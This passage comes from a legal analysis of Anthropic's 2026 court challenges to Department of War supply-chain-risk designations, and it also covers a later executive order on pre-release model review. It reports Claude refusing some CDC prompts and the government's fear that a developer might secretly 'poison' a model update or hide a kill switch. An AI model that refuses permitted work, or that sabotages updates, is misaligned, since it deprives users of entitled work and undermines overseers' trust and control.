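Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, relying on both statutes. Anthropic received two letters on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

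On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defense companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the D.C. Circuit's opinion, dates the order to March 6. According to Anthropic's March 9 petition, also in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's collection, the FASCSA notice covers the company's current and future products, including those it supplies through subcontracts, and lasts until the Secretary changes or ends it in writing.

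Anthropic had to sue before it saw the department's reasons. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received the FASCSA determination itself only on March 19. The department denied reconsideration on June 3, two weeks after the oral argument. Anthropic filed a second petition against that denial, and the court joined it to the first on June 24, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

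Other officials were meanwhile eager to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which the company announced on April 7 for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, soon began deploying it.

### Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252

Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation on August 27. Michael had argued that restrictive contract terms gave Anthropic a veto and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She held that the statute concerns "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Under that reading, a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

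The government's lawyers had a better argument, that a company this hostile might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way, even if the terms themselves weren't sabotage. Judges normally defer to the military's predictions about security. Judge Lin agreed that she owed deference, but found nothing in the record to support this prediction. The negotiations had been mostly cordial for months, and the government could point only to public criticism, firm bargaining and one employee's question about an operation, on which the company took no further action.

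The technical evidence also went against the government. Anthropic showed, with uncontradicted evidence, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the department. The model changes only when a new version completely replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before the department decides whether to deploy it. In a declaration of March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks in new versions, and by the summer the government had narrowed its concern to "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly corrupt an update. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason for treating Claude differently.

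Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, thinks the judge undervalued that distrust. Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces real operational uncertainty when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. An officer planning a mission does need to know that the software will work as directed, but this is mainly a reason to choose another vendor, which Judge Lin left the department free to do. Section 3252 requires a risk of subversion by an adversary, which the uncertainty Thayer describes doesn't establish.

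Judge Lin also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His six letters to congressional committees were identical, and none contained the required discussion. Michael assessed the risk himself, although the department's regulations give that task to the under secretary for intelligence. He said his office had taken over AI-related assessments after reorganizations in 2025, but nobody had amended the regulations.

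The government replied that any mistakes were harmless. Under the harmless error rule, a court overlooks an agency's procedural mistake if the mistake clearly had no effect on the procedure or the decision. The government's lawyers argued that Hegseth had already made up his mind, so following the steps would not have changed anything. Judge Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, and Congress might have reacted if he had briefed it properly. Her reasoning is persuasive, because otherwise an official could excuse himself from any required procedure by deciding early.

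The timing made the official reasons look like a pretext. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may start with a preferred outcome, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Here, Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and Hegseth signed the designation the day after that. Judge Lin compared the case to *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a question to the census. She treated Michael's friendly email as further evidence of pretext but did not need it to reach her conclusion.

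The government asked the judge to send the designation back for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. She declined because the errors were substantive and the government had not shown that more than five months under her preliminary injunction had caused any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on FASCSA

The government told the D.C. Circuit that the California ruling did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions" under different statutes (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion on September 25. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Henderson dissented.

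Judge Katsas relied less than Michael had on the company's hostility and more on how it builds Claude. His argument about the statute has four steps:

1. A company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive.
2. Anthropic does this whenever it trains a new version of Claude, because it builds in limits on what the model will do.
3. These limits can deny the military a function that it needs.
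4. The department may respond with a clean break and exclude Claude altogether.

#### Whether manipulation needs a bad motive

The majority used dictionary definitions of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant or allow"), according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). On this reading, the legal test depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA and other trade groups had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

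Judge Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation but reached the opposite conclusion. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also relied on the statute's legislative history (the reports and debates that preceded it). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agreed that Congress's own words are a better guide here than a dictionary.

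The text offers some support for both readings. The majority's reading is supported by the fact that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the four verbs, and someone can extract data without wishing any harm. Congress also chose "any person" over "an adversary", the term in the older definition it had as a model. But if "manipulate" covers every way of controlling a product, it also covers sabotage and malicious functions, so Congress had little reason to list them. Courts usually try to avoid readings that make words redundant, and they often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows two items that involve hostile acts. Judge Henderson's reading of the list as a whole is better, in part because the statute's title is about supply chain security, and a company's openly stated limits don't fit that subject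 well.

#### Whether training a new version counts

This step solves a problem the government had in California. Anthropic can't reach a model after delivering it, so it can't interfere with the model during an operation. But it does control what the model is like before delivery. Judge Katsas noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it on a "constitution", a written set of principles about matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. He quoted Amodei's statement that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". If the department depends on future versions of Claude, Anthropic's training decisions can affect what the department's staff can do.

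The majority found that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In one known incident, in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, as Judge Lin recounted. The department uses Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security work. Claude Gov's built-in monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy on the department's systems. The CDC incident shows that trained refusals can obstruct government work, but it is weaker evidence that Claude Gov would refuse a lawful military order.

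Judge Henderson objected that the majority had treated an openly stated contractual limit as manipulation. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department thinks unreasonable. Her own reading excludes Claude's training because Anthropic does not conceal its limits, but would include a secret instruction to fail in combat.

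The majority's argument also applies to every other developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and so manipulate their products in the dictionary sense. The department would need another reason to single out Anthropic, and the obvious one is that Anthropic refused the department's contract terms. Judge Katsas accepted that reason, writing that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a term the department considered essential. He and Judge Lin also disagreed on the separate issue of whether the exclusion was retaliation for speech.

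#### Whether Claude might deny the military something it needs

The majority's most important evidence on this point was a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude in a military operation then under way abroad. Judge Katsas wrote that the dispute left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

Judge Lin described what appears to be the same incident very differently. An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a company that supplied the department's operational software. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the department before the break that he had no objection to it.

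Both accounts can be accurate. A vendor's question during an operation could reasonably alarm an officer even if the vendor never intended to interfere. The majority needed only reasonable support for a finding of risk, and the company's decision to train its model around its own values provides some. But nobody described a military task that Claude Gov had refused, so the finding depends on how much deference the court owed Hegseth.

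#### Whether the department could make a clean break

FASCSA allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The department could consider keeping the version of Claude it had already tested, testing each new version more thoroughly, or letting its own contract with Anthropic end. The majority decided that the department could instead break with Anthropic completely.

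The department has good reasons to remove Claude from all its systems. Tests cannot cover every situation in a war, and a model may refuse a request for the first time when lives depend on it. Canceling only the department's own contracts would also leave Claude in systems that other contractors build for the department. The government raised the concern about contractors in California too, but Judge Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention it and that ordinary procurement rules already offered ways to control subcontractors.

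According to CCIA, Judge Henderson devoted her dissent to the meaning of "supply chain risk". If Anthropic poses no such risk, the department cannot use FASCSA against it even for a narrow exclusion, so there is no need to choose among the alternatives. Judge Lin's ruling challenges the clean break more directly. She applied nearly identical words in section 3252 and required some sign that officials had considered milder measures.

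### The urgency claim and the late notice

FASCSA normally requires an agency to warn the supplier and hear its response before deciding. Hegseth excluded Anthropic first and gave notice afterwards, relying on the exception for an urgent national security interest. Morse notes that the D.C. Circuit accepted the immediate exclusion on that ground. Under the exception, the agency must still give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem.

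The government had some basis for claiming urgency. American forces were in an active conflict, and the department was relying on software from a company it was openly disputing with. But Hegseth had given Anthropic three days to accept his terms and wanted Claude to remain available for up to six months, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract the morning after the determination. In its request for a stay, Anthropic argued that the government contradicted itself by banning Claude from contractors' work immediately while requiring the company to keep supplying it to the department. The government could answer that it can stop new purchases in a day, while removing software from military systems takes months. That explains the phase-out, but not why the department could not hear from Anthropic before acting.

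Anthropic had no right to any particular contract, so for its Fifth Amendment due process claim it had to show that it had lost something else the Constitution protects. Judge Lin applied the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which the government must provide fair procedures when it damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. The designation labeled Anthropic a danger to national security and ended its right to compete for certain federal work.

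Judge Lin relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar sensors. The Department of War had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that before listing a company, the government must notify it, disclose the unclassified material it plans to use and allow a written rebuttal, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Judge Lin saw no reason to give an American company fewer protections. The department later filed the entire record in public, so it could hardly claim that secrecy had prevented it from explaining its decision.

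Judge Katsas found no violation because the department promptly notified Anthropic, explained its reasons and then gave it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Anthropic received notice one day after the department made the determination and received the determination itself fifteen days later. The department took until June 3 to deny reconsideration.

The two courts also considered different risks. Michael's memorandum relied on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could access deployed models. Late notice mattered to that decision because the company could have corrected the mistake quickly if anyone had asked. It matters less to the risk that Judge Katsas described, because Anthropic admits that it trains limits into Claude. Even on his theory, though, the delay did some harm, because an earlier hearing would have given the company a chance to explain how Claude Gov differs from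 the commercial version and to propose milder measures.

### A drone maker with a published limit

Suppose a company sells drones whose software prevents them from flying near civilian airports. The company publishes this limit in its manual and applies it to all customers. The Army buys some of the drones and wants to fly them at an airport it is defending.

On the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, the drone maker seems to fit the definition. It is a "person", it has controlled the product's design, and the software will not perform a function the Army needs. It acted only to prevent accidents, but its motive doesn't matter. Each software update that keeps the limit would be another act of manipulation.

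Even then, the Secretary could exclude the company only if he found that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He would have trouble making the second finding if the company offers an unlocked version for military customers, and perhaps also if the Army can easily buy another drone. The majority's reading is therefore less alarming if courts enforce these requirements strictly, but the judges in Anthropic's case gave the department considerable deference on them.

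If the drones had no such software and the company only had customers promise by contract not to fly near airports, it would be harder to say that the company manipulates the product, because it would control nothing about how the drone flies. A vendor could therefore be safer with a limit it cannot enforce than with one it can. This distinction makes sense for the Army, since only the enforced limit can ground a drone, but it makes less sense as a way to find security threats, because the vendor has disclosed both limits.

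Judge Henderson would treat the company as a supply chain risk only if it did something deceptive, such as hiding a switch that grounds the drones during a battle. Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 gives the same result. Under either reading, the Army could still reject the drones, but it couldn't use a power meant for use against saboteurs to remove them from other contractors' military work.

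The majority's best argument is that a drone that won't take off puts soldiers in the same danger whatever the vendor intended. However, the Army can plan around a limit described in the manual but not around a hidden switch. That difference is a good reason to reserve exclusion, which involves delayed notice and harms a company's reputation, for hidden threats.

### The petition for rehearing and the Ninth Circuit appeal

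Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 for rehearing by the panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It said the panel contradicted Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedents as well as Judge Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned American companies now risk punishment for refusing the department's demands.

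A conflict with a district court in another circuit, about a different statute, gives the D.C. Circuit little reason to reconsider. The argument from *Hesai* is stronger, because the same court had just required notice before a harmful designation. The department can distinguish that case because FASCSA has an explicit exception for urgent cases, but a statute cannot excuse the government from due process. The court had not ruled on the petition as of November 20.

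The government's Ninth Circuit appeal, No. 26-2011, concerns only the March preliminary injunction. Judge Lin's final ruling has superseded that injunction, so the government must appeal the final ruling to revive the section 3252 designation. Winning that appeal would change little in practice while the FASCSA exclusion remains in force, because the exclusion already keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

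### What contractors must do now

A company's duties depend on whom it is working for:

- For the Department of War, a contractor must follow the exclusion in its contracts and may not supply Claude or bring in Anthropic as a subcontractor where those terms apply. FASCSA now provides the legal basis for this, since Judge Lin annulled the other designation.
- For private customers, it may use Claude, because the government conceded in court that no statute authorized the broader ban in Hegseth's post.
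- For civilian agencies, the department's exclusion does not apply. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, noted before the final rulings that the government had issued no separate FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic and no government-wide instructions to carry out Trump's post.

A company with several kinds of customers has to separate its work for each. For example, an aerospace firm could let its engineers use Claude to write maintenance software for an airline, but would have to keep Claude out of its work on a targeting system for the Air Force if that contract contains the exclusion. This is harder when both projects use the same coding assistant. The firm also has to check its subcontractors, since one of them might build Claude into a component without telling the firm.

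These duties would continue even if the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case, because Hegseth's exclusion would remain in force until the court suspended or annulled it or he withdrew it.

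## When cutting off a contractor becomes punishment for speech

The government can usually stop buying from a contractor without giving a reason, but it may not do so to punish the contractor for what it says. Anthropic argued in both of its cases that officials had punished it for its speech. The government answered that it acted because the company refused a contract term, and that the First Amendment does not protect such a refusal. Both courts considered the same few weeks of early 2026, but Judge Lin believed Anthropic and the D.C. Circuit believed the government.

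### What a retaliation claim requires

In a First Amendment retaliation case, the plaintiff must prove three elements:

1. It engaged in protected speech.
2. The government took a seriously harmful action against it. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again.
3. The speech caused the action.

Causation is usually the hard part because officials often have several motives. The Ninth Circuit uses a two-step test for mixed motives, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed in August. The plaintiff must first show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor". The burden then shifts to the government, which wins if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

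The Supreme Court introduced this defense in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about the dress code for teachers, but who had also made obscene gestures at students. The Court gave the board a chance to show that it would have let him go even if he had not called the station, because otherwise an employee about to lose his job could protect it by criticizing his employer.

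By the same logic, Anthropic could not escape the consequences of refusing a contract term just by publishing its reasons. For those consequences to count as punishment for speech, its public statements had to have made a difference to what the government did.

### The rule for contractors

Public employees have somewhat weaker speech rights against their employer than citizens have against the state. *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) concerned a teacher fired for a letter to a newspaper about school finances. The Supreme Court weighed the employee's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. It applied the same balancing in *Umbehr* to a trash hauler who lost his county contract after criticizing the commissioners. An agency can therefore sometimes drop a contractor whose public attacks disrupt their work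 together, even though it could not punish an ordinary citizen for the same words.

Judge Lin decided that the *Pickering* balancing test did not apply to Anthropic because the government had done much more than end a contract. It had barred the company from every federal agency and told private firms to stop dealing with it. It had also made a public example of the company, presumably to influence other AI developers and defense contractors, which she considered an exercise of the government's power over the public at large. The government's lawyer conceded that the test covers only decisions to keep or end contractual relationships.

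She added that the government would lose under *Pickering* too, since its measures went far beyond what the risk of a secretly corrupted model could justify. Her argument is convincing for the ban on private business with Anthropic, but less so for the section 3252 designation alone, which kept the company out of purchases for national security systems and so resembles a buyer's decision. But the government had agreed that the judge should consider all the measures together.

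### Trump's post of February 27

At 3:47 p.m., before Hegseth's 5:00 p.m. deadline, Trump published a post calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accusing it of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Department of War into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He said the government would not do business with the company again. He also threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it did not help during the phase-out.

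Trump's post had no number, unlike an executive order, and cited no statute. The Pentagon argued in court that neither his post nor Hegseth's had legal standing, so they could not be causing irreparable harm, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*.

The agencies had acted without waiting for anything more formal. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it the next day. On March 2, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was dropping Anthropic's products at the President's direction. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent the company stop-work orders. FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reported that by late March, Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts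 or stopped using its technology. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

The informality probably hurt the government in court. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a federal employees' union's retaliation claim against an executive order. That order contained no retaliatory language, and the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points issued with it. Judge Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put their insults in the same texts as their commands. A government lawyer drafting an executive order would very likely have removed the insults.

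### The preliminary injunction of March 26

Judge Lin's main evidence of motive was the officials' own writing. In their posts, officials attacked Anthropic's attitude and ideology, and in its records the department justified the designation partly by citing the company's "hostile manner through the press". She inferred that the government was punishing Anthropic for bringing public scrutiny to its contract demands, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

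The judge also relied on timing. The department had vetted and praised Anthropic, and moved against it only after the company raised its concerns publicly, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*. The measures also did not fit the stated problem. If officials were worried about the chain of command, she wrote, they could simply stop using Claude.

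The government's lawyers said the designation stemmed from Anthropic's attempt to restrict the military's use of its models, not from the company's open opposition. They argued that by trying to dictate policy, the company had destroyed the trust a military supplier needs and created a risk of "future sabotage", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

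Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that none of the measures would have happened if the company had accepted the department's terms. This was a good answer to the claim that officials feared a saboteur, since a signed agreement would hardly have removed that fear. But it risked weakening the speech claim, because it suggested that the company's refusal to sign, rather than its speech, caused the measures. The D.C. Circuit adopted that explanation six months later.

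The injunction barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. It also barred the Department of War from enforcing Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings or the section 3252 designation. The government could still do anything it could lawfully have done before the posts. For example, an agency could let its Claude contract expire because a competitor was cheaper, but it could not cancel the contract to comply with Trump's directive.

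Judge Lin suspended her order for seven days to give the government time to appeal. Emil Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" on X and said it contained "dozens of factual errors". The government appealed on the seventh day but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction took effect. In August, the government requested another seven-day delay, and Lin refused.

### What the August 27 judgment decided about speech

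The government's broadest argument was that the case involved only a contract dispute and no speech. Judge Lin rejected it, citing two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court recognized that a union's bargaining over public employees' pay and benefits can be speech on a matter of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court let the NRA pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to cut ties with the group because of its advocacy. Officials therefore cannot avoid the First Amendment merely by acting through business relationships. Judge Lin counted both Anthropic's public statements and its private explanations to the department as protected speech.

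Judge Lin now had evidence of motive in Michael's memorandum of March 2. Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an unacceptable threat during the negotiations, and he listed the steps. Judge Lin took this to mean that the risk rose "principally" because of the company's publicity, which somewhat overstates what he wrote. Michael began with the restrictive terms of service and the company's alleged demand for a role in approving operations, and only then mentioned the press. The memorandum is good evidence that speech was a substantial motive, but weaker evidence that it was the main one.

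The government still had its defense that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without any public statements. Judge Lin gave three reasons for rejecting it:

- In its own filings, the government said it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company.
- The department had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without questioning its trustworthiness. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.
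- The department kept negotiating in private while it punished the company in public, which suggested to her that the publicity was what officials objected to.

At oral argument, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. Judge Lin thought it would under long-settled law. She did not decide Anthropic's separate claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and punished it for petitioning the government.

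### What she decided about the President's directive

Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to issue the directive and that he had issued it to punish speech.

The first argument failed. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes and Congress's control over spending only in passing. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, so the company also had to show that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority. Judge Lin found that it had not. The ruling leaves open whether a President can order the whole government to stop buying from one company for a legitimate reason.

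The court accepted the second argument, that even if Trump had the power to give the instruction, the agencies could not carry it out to punish protected speech. Trump was not a defendant, so the judgment binds the agencies, including some that had taken only temporary steps, such as NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Judge Lin decided that annulling the designation was not enough, because without an injunction agencies could resume the ban under Trump's post.

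### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Judge Katsas agreed with Anthropic that the First Amendment protects its advocacy on AI safety and that excluding Claude plainly harmed the company. But he found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces.

His main evidence was the department's history with Anthropic. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it the July 2025 contract and tried to expand its use of Claude. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when the talks broke down over the "all lawful uses" term.

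Anthropic pointed to Hegseth's post, which complained about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Judge Katsas replied that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully. He also thought the post was mostly about the contract, since Hegseth called the company's behavior a textbook case of how not to do business with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for full access. He concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Judge Henderson did not reach the speech claim because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

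The history is good evidence that the department did not mind Anthropic's general views on AI. It is much weaker evidence of whether officials minded the company's newer and more embarrassing criticism of their own demands. At the start of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Judge Katsas described the claim as being about Anthropic's support for more AI regulation. Judge Lin focused mainly on what the company said about the contract dispute in January and February.

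### Whether both courts can be right

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government actions | Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, considered together | The FASCSA exclusion |
| Main evidence of motive | Both posts, Michael's memorandum, the negotiators' emails and the timing of the threats | The earlier contracts, the February ultimatum and Hegseth's post |
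| Who had to prove what | The government had to prove that it would have acted anyway | Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion |
| Reading of Hegseth's post | He was punishing the company's rhetoric and ideology | He was objecting to a refused contract term |

The rulings are compatible as far as they concern different actions. The D.C. Circuit did not review Trump's government-wide ban, and its explanation for the FASCSA exclusion doesn't fit that ban very well, because the Treasury had no dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

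The two courts' rulings on the two designations are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same failed negotiation, so it would be strange if he meant only one of them to punish speech. The different burdens of proof could explain the opposite results if the evidence were evenly balanced, because the party with the burden loses a tie. But neither court treated the evidence as evenly balanced, so at least one of them is probably wrong about Hegseth's motive.

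The February 24 meeting is the best support for the D.C. Circuit's position. By Anthropic's own account, Hegseth said that if the company did not accept his terms, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. The threat covered almost everything that followed, came two days before Amodei published his refusal, and depended on whether Anthropic signed. Judge Lin answers that the threat came only after weeks of press coverage, including Amodei's February 12 interview with the New York Times. The coverage may have prompted it, but Hegseth had required the "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts on January 9, and an ultimatum is a fairly normal step when a supplier keeps refusing.

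Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for Judge Lin's reading, because it lists hostile publicity as a reason the risk had grown. Judge Katsas discussed the post in his speech analysis but not those lines of the memorandum. The word "strong-arm", which Trump and Hegseth both used, is weaker evidence for her reading. She took it to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the department change vendors. But Trump went on in the same sentence to complain about Anthropic's terms of service, which fits the D.C. Circuit's reading better.

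Most likely, the refusal triggered the measures and the public criticism made them harsher. If so, the D.C. Circuit's finding is defensible for the military exclusion, which the department would probably have imposed even on a company that refused without public criticism. Judge Lin's finding is strongest for Trump's post, in which he gave the company's supposed politics as a reason for cutting it off from agencies that had no stake in the disputed term.

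### Separating the refusal from the criticism

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" demand and voiced criticism at the same time, so it is hard to judge which led to the penalty. Comparing three developers that face the same demand and the same penalty helps.

A developer that refuses a government demand without giving reasons would probably lose a First Amendment claim in either court, although it could still argue that the penalty violated a statute or due process. Michael Dorf, a constitutional law professor, discussed a similar case in Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). A company sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service on the condition that rangers use them only to relocate wolves and coyotes. The service demands the right to any lawful use, the company refuses because it suspects that rangers will kill the animals, and the government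 punishes it. Dorf calls this retaliation for conduct, since the refusal isn't speech even though it may rest on principle.

Dorf allows for one possible exception. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create expression she objected to. A language model is closer to expression than a trap is, so a developer might argue that the government was compelling it to speak. Anthropic did not make this claim in its complaint.

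The second developer refuses and publishes its objections, as Anthropic did. Whether it wins depends on what would have happened to the silent developer. The courts had no real example of a silent refusal, because every other large supplier the department approached is known to have signed. Under Judge Lin's approach, the government must prove that it would have treated a silent refusal the same way, which is difficult if officials have complained in writing about the publicity. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the government can more easily win by pointing to the refusal.

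Both approaches can be abused. Officials who want to punish a critic can demand a contract term they know the critic will reject, then cite the rejection. A company that expects to be dropped can go public first and call whatever follows retaliation, which is the problem the Supreme Court worried about in *Mt. Healthy*. Judge Lin's approach also gives officials a reason to keep their motives out of their posts and memoranda.

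The third developer criticizes the clause but signs it. If the government then excludes it, a refusal to sign cannot explain the decision, so this company has the strongest speech claim of the three. Microsoft came fairly close to this position. FedScoop reported that Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case, and by early May it had accepted terms similar to the ones Anthropic refused. The department still did business with Microsoft, which suggests that it cared more about signatures than about criticism. But the evidence is weak, because a legal brief is much milder than a chief executive's public refusal.

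The government's fear of sabotage complicates the third case. If Anthropic's opinions make it likely to tamper with Claude, signing a contract would not change that. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this fear. Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block functions the department considered contractually authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A signed contract would not rule that out either, but a company that signs has at least agreed that the military may use those functions.

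The department might someday exclude a developer that has accepted every term, arguing that the developer's public statements show it can't be trusted. Judge Lin would require some evidence of likely sabotage besides the statements. The D.C. Circuit has not had to say what it would require, because in Anthropic's case it could point to the company's refusal to accept the department's terms.

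## Whether the federal review of new models is voluntary

The Department of War could press its terms on developers because it was their customer. In Executive Order 14409, Trump asked developers for access to their most capable models before release, independent of any sale. He called the arrangement voluntary, but critics call it de facto licensing, meaning that developers don't release a model without the government's approval even though no law requires that approval.

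### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review of new models.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order provides no appeal. Only cyber capabilities count, so the ability to design pathogens would not bring a model under the order.

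Clause (b) lists what developers can do under the voluntary framework:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- choose, together with the government, the "trusted partners" that will get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

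The clause counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Trump did not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have a model before the public does, so in principle it could stay with them and the government indefinitely.

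Clause (c) is a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3. Officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves, so Lutnick could put export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Section 5 also includes the usual provision that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for ignoring the disclaimer.

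Trump gave up little by including it. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute authorizing it, and the order cites none.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump put off signing it in May because he worried that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped persuade him to wait, and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had also fought for weeks over how mandatory the program should be.

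### The release of GPT-5.6

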